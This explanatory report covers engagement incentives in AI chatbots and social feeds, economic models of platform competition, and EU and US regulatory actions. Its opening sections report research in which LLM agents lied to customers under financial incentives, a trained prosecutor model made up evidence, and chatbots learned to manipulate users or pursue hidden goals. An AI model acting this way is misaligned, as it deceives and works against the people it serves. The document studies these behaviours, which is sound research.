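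*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had a financial reason to deny customers something they were owed. The researchers first confirmed that each agent knew what the customer was entitled to, so that they could tell lies from ignorance. Fine-tuning that favoured the company's interests did not significantly increase how often the agents lied, while training for honesty reduced it. These training experiments were small and could have missed a moderate effect. Among 18 models without such training, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never lied under the financial incentive and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. Results from one small model are therefore a poor guide to what another would do, though neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8 received the kind of training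 that Williams and colleagues or Wei and colleagues used.

### What simulated people leave out

In all of these training experiments, the simulated users' reactions determine which replies are rewarded. Williams and colleagues wrote prompts that made some users approve of harmful advice, and made the booking tool fail every time. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it would happen in practice. In three of the four settings, the same Llama model that they were training as the chatbot also played the users, so the chatbot may have learned to give replies that appealed to that model in particular.

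Experiments with people support some of the assumptions. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements taught models to persuade evaluators that wrong answers were right. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden goal. Participants' odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. People can therefore reward a chatbot that works against them, at least in the short term. However, when Meta trained its assistant on hearts from real users, the clearest hack that Han and colleagues found was the early goodbyes, which were much milder. Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety, unlike Williams and colleagues' basic set-up.

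Real audiences can also check claims, which can change whether lying is rewarded. The juror in Wei and colleagues' experiment had no independent way to investigate the case, and the trained prosecutor made up evidence in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a sceptical one. In the customer-service experiment, by contrast, customers could look up the company's policy. Distrustful customers caught 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most, while trusting customers caught 32%. The agents lied about equally often to both groups, but they weren't learning from the outcome. An agent trained on whether its lies succeeded might have learned to lie only to customers who didn't check.

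El and Zou argue that simulated audiences will become more realistic if people start using AI assistants to shop for them, because real customers would then be language models too. Such an assistant could compare every claim in a sales pitch with the manufacturer's specifications, which few human shoppers do. If it only read the pitches and picked the more appealing one, as GPT-4o-mini did in their experiment, sellers would have the same incentive to train against it.

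## Whether competition between platforms helps or harms users

Facebook and OpenAI have both prioritised return visits over changes that seemed better for users, and both were competing with other companies for those users' time. Researchers disagree about whether this competition makes feeds and chatbots better or worse.

### Too little competition or too much

Cooper and Arnao, of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that competition is weak, and that platforms would have to design their products around what users want if users had many good substitutes. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, so users may stay on a dominant one even if they prefer a rival's design. A large network also collects more data, which helps it choose content and target advertising. Because users pay nothing, the company makes its money by selling their attention to advertisers.

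They point to better designs that platforms barely use, such as ranking by user surveys and "bridging" systems, which promote posts that people on opposing sides approve of. So far, platforms have used bridging only for notes that add context to posts, not to rank a main feed.

Others argue that competition for attention makes feeds worse. They reason that a platform that shows less compulsive content loses users' time, and the advertising revenue that comes with it, to one that shows more. *Moloch's Bargain* applied this argument to language models, although the competing models it studied never adapted to each other. Company records offer some support. OpenAI's Code Orange message cited record competitive pressure when a less validating model failed to connect with users. Facebook weakened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts after a test in which people opened the app less often,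 but the test did not show whether they had gone to a rival or put down their phones.

TikTok's rise complicates the view that competition improves feeds. TikTok was a successful new entrant, and YouTube and Instagram responded by building similar products. Cooper and Arnao argue that TikTok found a better way to maximise predicted engagement, which benefits advertisers much more than users. Its competitors also depend on advertising and face the same incentives.

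This reply is a substantial concession, because it implies that another platform funded by advertising may just add another engagement-driven feed. The two sides still disagree about whether users would choose a healthier feed if they had the option. The answer depends on whether people notice what a feed does to them and leave because of it.

### A dominant platform and its rival

In *Addictive Platform Design*, Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026) model competition between a dominant platform and a rival. Each platform chooses $h$, the share of harmful content in its feed, from 0 to 1. They define harmful content as content that lowers users' well-being but makes them spend more time on the platform. At any given $h$, the dominant platform gives users more value than the rival does, because it has better data and more users.

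Some users are aware of the harm and join whichever platform leaves them better off, or neither if both would make them worse off. The rest are naive and ignore the harm when they choose. Someone who knows about the harm but gives too little weight to the future will behave like a naive user, because a feed's pleasures come at once and its harm builds up slowly.

Raising $h$ earns a platform more from each user but may drive the aware ones away. Let $\rho$ be the share of aware users, $e(h)$ the engagement of each user, and $\hat h$ the most harmful content that the dominant platform can show without losing the aware users. If both groups are equally profitable, the platform does better by giving up the aware users when

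$$(1-\rho)\,e(1) > e(\hat h)$$

A dominant platform can show only harmful content and keep just its naive users, or it can limit harmful content enough to keep everyone. A rival gives aware users somewhere else to go, which lowers $\hat h$, the largest amount of harmful content the platform can show without losing them. This reduces what the platform earns by keeping everyone, but not what it earns by keeping only naive users. Competition may therefore lead the platform to let aware users leave and show naive users only harmful content.

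### When a better alternative makes the feed worse

In a simplified example, each user's engagement is $1 + h$. The dominant platform gives users a benefit of $0.6 - h$. The rival never shows harmful content and gives a benefit of 0.5, while staying off both is worth 0. Naive users always join the dominant platform.

Without the rival, the dominant platform can raise $h$ to 0.6 before aware users leave. With the rival, it has to offer them at least 0.5 to keep them, so $h$ can be no higher than 0.1. This assumes that aware users stay if the two platforms are equally good. The table shows what the dominant platform earns from each strategy, with the total number of users set to 1.

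| Share of users who are aware | No rival: keep everyone ($h = 0.6$) | With rival: keep everyone ($h = 0.1$) | Keep only naive users ($h = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

If 30% of users are aware, a monopolist chooses $h = 0.6$, because keeping everyone brings in 1.6, while choosing $h = 1$ and losing the aware users brings in 1.4. With a rival, keeping everyone brings in only 1.1, so the dominant platform gives up the aware users and chooses $h = 1$. If 60% are aware, the dominant platform does better by keeping them, and the rival forces it to lower $h$ from 0.6 to 0.1. If only 10% are aware, it chooses $h = 1$ with or without a rival.

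The rival in this example behaves unusually well. If it can also choose $h$, its best choice depends on what the dominant platform does. Suppose 30% of users are aware and the dominant platform has set $h = 1$. The rival can raise its own $h$ to 0.5, because aware users have nowhere better to go. The dominant platform can then win them back by cutting its $h$ to just below 0.6, which raises its revenue from 1.4 to nearly 1.6. The two platforms keep undercutting each other until the dominant platform reaches 0.4. Below that, it would earn less than the 1.4 available from naive users alone, so it returns to $h = 1$. The rival then raises its $h$ again, and the cycle repeats.

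When between 20% and 45% of users are aware, no pair of fixed choices is stable, and in equilibrium both platforms vary their choices at random. At 30%, the dominant platform chooses $h = 1$ about 87% of the time and otherwise picks a value between 0.4 and 0.6. The rival chooses 0.5 about 58% of the time and otherwise picks a value between 0.3 and 0.5. Real companies don't choose their feeds at random, and Banchio and colleagues interpret the instability as a sign that small changes in awareness or regulation can move a platform from a very harmful feed to a much safer one.

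This table gives the average benefit to users, including the harm that naive users overlook.

| Share of users who are aware | No rival | Rival fixed at $h = 0$ | Both choose freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.36 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When users can choose freely, competition makes no difference if few of them are aware. If 30% are aware, it does harm, mostly to naive users, and if 60% are, it helps everyone. Banchio and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds more generally, provided the dominant platform has a large enough advantage to keep the naive users.

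### What the model implies for policy

The paper's first main result is that users are better off in an equilibrium where everybody joins the dominant platform than in one where some join the rival. To keep everyone, the dominant platform has to match the best offer the rival could make. Once aware users leave, it has no reason to limit harmful content, and the rival can add harmful content too because its users have no good alternative. The result holds however small the dominant platform's advantage is.

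In the example with 60% of users aware, everyone joins the dominant platform, but they get a benefit of 0.5 only because they could join the rival instead. Without the rival they would get nothing, so this result is not a defence of monopoly.

The second result is that policies that make rivals stronger, such as letting users take their data with them, cannot help users if few of them are aware. Suppose 10% are aware and the rival improves, so that it gives users $0.55 - h$ instead of $0.5 - h$. The dominant platform still chooses $h = 1$, and the rival raises its $h$ from 0.5 to 0.55, so the rival's users still get zero.

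A stronger rival can harm users when many of them are aware. When 47% are aware, the dominant platform earns 1.1 by keeping everyone and 1.06 from naive users alone, so it chooses $h = 0.1$. After the rival improves, keeping everyone would earn only 1.05, and the dominant platform chooses $h = 1$ about 65% of the time.

The third result is that raising awareness, through campaigns or warning labels, reduces harmful content but can give the dominant platform the whole market, as it does in the example at 60%. The rival, left with no users, may close if it has fixed costs. The dominant platform would then be a monopolist and could go back to $h = 0.6$.

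How many users need to be aware depends on numbers nobody has measured. In one of the paper's illustrations, the dominant platform stops relying on naive users alone when 8% of users are aware, and it keeps all users when 14% are. Both thresholds depend on parameters the researchers chose, including a very large weight on harm, so they don't show which situation Instagram or TikTok is in.

The model also assumes that platforms know how harmful their content is, but Facebook learned only from later research that its interaction score was rewarding toxic posts. Banchio and colleagues report that their main results still hold under several other changes to the model, including users who join both platforms, users who differ in how much harm they take into account, and network effects.

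### Users who copy what works

An earlier simulation is more favourable to competition. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) models a network of users who repeatedly play a game with their contacts. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator loses 1. Users imitate contacts who are doing better. When they want to drop a contact who defects, a recommender suggests a replacement.

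Carvalho measures engagement by the number of contacts users replace, and social good by the final share of cooperators. These goals can conflict, because people surrounded by defectors keep asking for new contacts. Users can also switch recommenders, again by imitating more successful contacts. The table gives averages over 30 runs with 1,000 users. Under the "local rule", a user has no recommender and replaces a dropped contact with one of that person's contacts.

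| Recommenders at the start | Final share of cooperators | Final share of users with the initial majority's recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement recommender only | 6% | – |
| Aligned recommender only | 52% | – |
| 90% local rule, 10% engagement | 0% | 93% |
| 90% local rule, 10% aligned | 36% | 43% |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned | 47% | 44% |
| 90% local rule, 10% a mixture | 43% | 23% |

An aligned recommender that starts with a tenth of users wins over more than half of a population that uses the engagement recommender. Cooperation then rises almost as high as it does when the aligned recommender has no competition. The engagement recommender does not spread among people who use the local rule.

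Competition helps users here because they decide whether to switch by comparing how well their contacts are actually doing, so a recommender that makes people worse off tends to lose them. Everyone behaves much like what Banchio and colleagues call an aware user, even without understanding what the recommender does. On a real platform, however, people can see that their friends use TikTok, but not how much better their friends would feel without it.

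The recommenders were also simpler than their names imply, because Carvalho could not train policies on such a large network and used fixed rules instead. The engagement recommender suggested people at random, and the aligned one suggested random cooperators, so neither could adapt to its competitor. Carvalho suggests that a recommender trained under competition might learn to treat users well until it dominates and then exploit them.

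### Competing recommendation agents

If people cannot judge platforms well, software might do it for them. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, a study from November 2026, give each user a personal agent that asks several platforms for recommendations and picks one. The platforms cannot change the value of what they offer, but they can exaggerate it. If an item is really worth $r$ to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform reports

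$$A = r + \lambda(1-r)$$

where $\lambda$ is 0 for an honest description and 1 for a claim that the item is perfect.

If agents believe these reports, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims perfection. The reports then contain no information, and the agent in effect chooses at random. Suppose a user's original platform offers items worth 0.6, and three competitors offer items worth 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Random choice gives an average of 0.525, which is less than the 0.6 the user got from the original platform alone, even though one competitor is much better. This happens even though each platform's payoff in the model depends on the value it actually delivers, because a platform gets nothing unless the agent picks it.

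The remedy is a credibility record. After the user consumes an item, the agent learns its true value and updates its estimate $\omega$ of how much that platform exaggerates:

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \omega + \eta\,(A - r - \omega)$$

The agent learns to subtract $\omega$ from the platform's claims, and $\eta$ sets how quickly it learns. If $\eta = 1$ and a platform describes an item worth 0.3 as perfect, the agent will subtract 0.7 from the platform's next claim.

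The agent learns only about platforms it tries, so each additional platform takes time to check. Suppose the original platform gives the user a benefit of 0.5, one competitor gives 1 and eight give nothing, and all ten claim to be perfect. Zheng and colleagues prove that the user's average benefit over the first five choices is at most 0.3, compared with 0.5 from staying on the original platform.

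The loss from exaggeration shrinks with experience. If each platform exaggerates by a steady amount and $\eta = 1$, the average loss over $T$ choices is at most $n/T$, where $n$ is the number of platforms. If honest comparison would have improved on the original platform by 0.2, then 50 choices among ten platforms are enough to guarantee that the user comes out no worse. With twenty platforms, the guarantee takes 100 choices. The guarantee weakens, and can disappear, if platforms keep changing how much they exaggerate.

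In an artificial market, credibility records eventually made users better off than they had been on their original platforms. In a second market based on Amazon data, the records helped correct exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had not switched platforms.

An agent like this could make a naive user harder to exploit, but only if it measures an item's true value to the user. Zheng and colleagues assume that it learns this value as soon as the user has consumed the item. An agent that inferred value from watch time would rate clip B highly because its viewer watched for twelve minutes, even though the clip left them worse off.

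### Advertising or subscription

Cooper and Arnao trace the problem to advertising, and AI companies are now choosing how much to depend on it. OpenAI and Google have added advertising to AI products, while Anthropic has kept Claude free of it. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for services that answer questions directly, such as ChatGPT. In the model, the company decides whether to include advertising in its answer to each query from a user who doesn't subscribe.

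Including advertising in an answer earns money immediately, while leaving it out makes the user more likely to keep using the service and eventually subscribe. The best policy is to show advertising only where its immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of leaving it out. The model also allows for people subscribing to escape advertising, so irritating them can have some commercial value.

Competition shifts the cutoff towards answers without advertising. A user accepts an answer over an alternative with probability $\sigma(v - v_0)$, where $v$ is the value of the answer and $v_0$ that of the alternative. Reward models use the same formula for choices between two replies. Suppose an answer is worth 1.5 without advertising and 1 with it. If the alternative is worth 0, advertising reduces the chance of acceptance from 82% to 73%, a loss of about a tenth. If a strong rival makes the alternative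 worth 1.5, advertising reduces the chance from 50% to 38%, a loss of about a quarter.

In simulations, policies with heavy advertising brought in more revenue at first but lost users and slowed subscription growth. Removing the advertising later did not fully undo the damage. The damage was greater when competition was stronger.

Competition helps in this model because users notice advertising at once and dislike it. But people may enjoy flattery and not realise that it is making their decisions worse. A rival that offers candid advice may therefore win fewer users than one that removes advertising.

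Subscriptions change some incentives. A subscriber who pays a flat fee brings in no more money by chatting for an extra hour, and each reply adds to the company's computing bill. But a company that depends on subscriptions still has to please its subscribers, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for them. Zhang and colleagues also assume in their main model that subscribers never leave, so we can learn little from it about what a company would do to keep them.

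### Platforms that users would rather did not exist

The analysis so far assumes that users who would be better off without a platform can leave without losing anything. In practice, a user who leaves while everyone else stays can end up worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that people use social media platforms they would rather did not exist. Banchio and colleagues cite this work as evidence that staying off social media can make people worse off through fear of missing out. They say their results extend to this case.

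To see such a trap in the example, suppose missing what friends are doing makes staying off the platform worth −0.3 instead of 0. A monopolist can now raise $h$ to 0.9 before aware users leave, because $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$. Everyone stays and gets −0.3, although they would all get 0 if the platform vanished. This can happen even if every user is aware, because staying is a sensible choice for each user while the others stay. Warning them about the harm would not change that choice.

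The trap weakens Facebook's argument that people will leave an app if it's bad for them. Someone who keeps using a platform prefers being on it with their friends to being off it without them, but this doesn't show that the platform has made them or their friends better off.

Users' ties to their friends also protect the dominant platform from competition. If moving to the rival means losing touch with friends, the rival's benefit of 0.5 falls to 0.2 for someone who moves alone. With 60% of users aware and the rival fixed at $h = 0$, the dominant platform can keep everyone at $h = 0.4$ instead of 0.1.

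Cooper and Arnao list mandatory interoperability as a possible remedy. It would let people on different platforms stay in contact, so users would lose nothing by moving. In the example with 60% aware, this brings $h$ back down to 0.1. With 40% aware, however, it makes the feed worse. Without interoperability, the dominant platform earns 1.4 if it keeps everyone at $h = 0.4$, compared with 1.2 if it keeps only naive users. With interoperability, keeping everyone earns only 1.1, so the platform gives up the aware users and chooses $h = 1$.

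### A limit that applies to every rival

A law could instead limit harmful content directly. Suppose 30% of users are aware and no platform may set $h$ above 0.5. The dominant platform can then earn at most 1.05 by serving only naive users, less than the 1.1 it earns by keeping everyone. To keep the aware users, it cuts $h$ to 0.1, far below the legal limit, and users' average benefit rises from −0.22 to 0.5.

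This depends on the limit applying to rivals too. The example assumes that naive users always join the dominant platform, but in the full model they join the platform whose feed appeals to them most. An exempt rival could set $h = 1$ and attract them. The platform that obeyed the law would then have less revenue, and the naive users would see as much harmful content as before.

Regulators also have no way to measure $h$. They can check every company's app for infinite scroll or autoplay, but these features are proxies for harm, and a platform could remove them and still train its feed to maximise watch time.

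Age limits are easier to apply uniformly. Australia has banned social media for people under 16, and Banchio and colleagues suggest that this could also benefit older users. If young users are more likely to be naive, removing them raises the share of aware users among those who remain. But the share may have to rise a lot to change a platform's behaviour. In the example, the dominant platform reliably chooses $h = 0.1$ when 45% of users are aware. If the share starts at 30%, the ban would have to remove almost half of all naive users and no aware ones to reach that level.

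### The European case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a common rule for large platforms. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The duties apply to all such platforms, but the European Commission enforces them one company at a time.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission found that constantly rewarding users with new content could put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok change the app's design. The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if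 its 2025 revenue reached $186 billion, the most ByteDance reportedly hoped for.

TikTok called the finding a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and said it would challenge it by every available means.

The Commission has since widened the case, issuing preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on the "For You" feed in November (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. This goes further than the complaint about infinite scroll because it challenges the basic logic of an engagement-based feed.

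In mid-November all three findings were still preliminary, so they had not yet led to a fine or a binding order to change the app. Isola notes that the latest finding has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that many leading platforms share the same harmful design and that Europe needs clear, binding rules for all of them. The model supports extending the rules to rivals, because if TikTok alone had to make its feed less absorbing, some of its users might move to Reels or YouTube.

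### The California trials

In the United States, lawsuits have put pressure on several rival platforms at once. More than 3,000 claims about social media addiction are before a state court in Los Angeles, and a similar number are before a federal court. Judges pick a few representative cases, called bellwethers, to go to trial first. The results are meant to show how likely the other claims are to succeed and how much each is worth (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*).

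Only one of the Los Angeles cases has reached a verdict. Early in 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a 20-year-old woman and awarded her $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Meta appealed, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube also appealed in July.

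The award is tiny for these companies, since Reels alone was bringing in about that much every hour in late 2025. But 3,000 awards of the same size would come to $18 billion.

Since then, the companies have avoided juries. TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled a case due for trial in July, and the plaintiff then dropped the claim against Meta. In the next case to go to trial, brought by two teenagers, Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled first, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled during the trial, on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The terms are confidential.

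Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have a decent defence, because it is hard to prove that a specific feature harmed a person. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid risking a massive verdict. Sarah Gardner, a long-standing critic of Snap, believes the company wanted to keep internal documents out of court. Such documents would matter beyond the trial, since much of what outsiders know about Facebook's interaction score comes from leaked internal documents.

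These settlements include no admission of liability and set no precedent, so they give rivals no rule to follow. Meta's agreement with US states is more substantial. In August a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Bansal describes the amount as a maximum and counts 52 attorneys general in the wider settlement. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Meta also agreed to sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook.

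Parts of the settlement reportedly depend on what Meta's rivals do. A company has good reason to want such terms if it expects to lose users by changing its feed alone, and regulators have reason to want them if users would otherwise move to a similar feed elsewhere. TikTok reached a separate agreement with Alabama in September and will pay at least $100 million.
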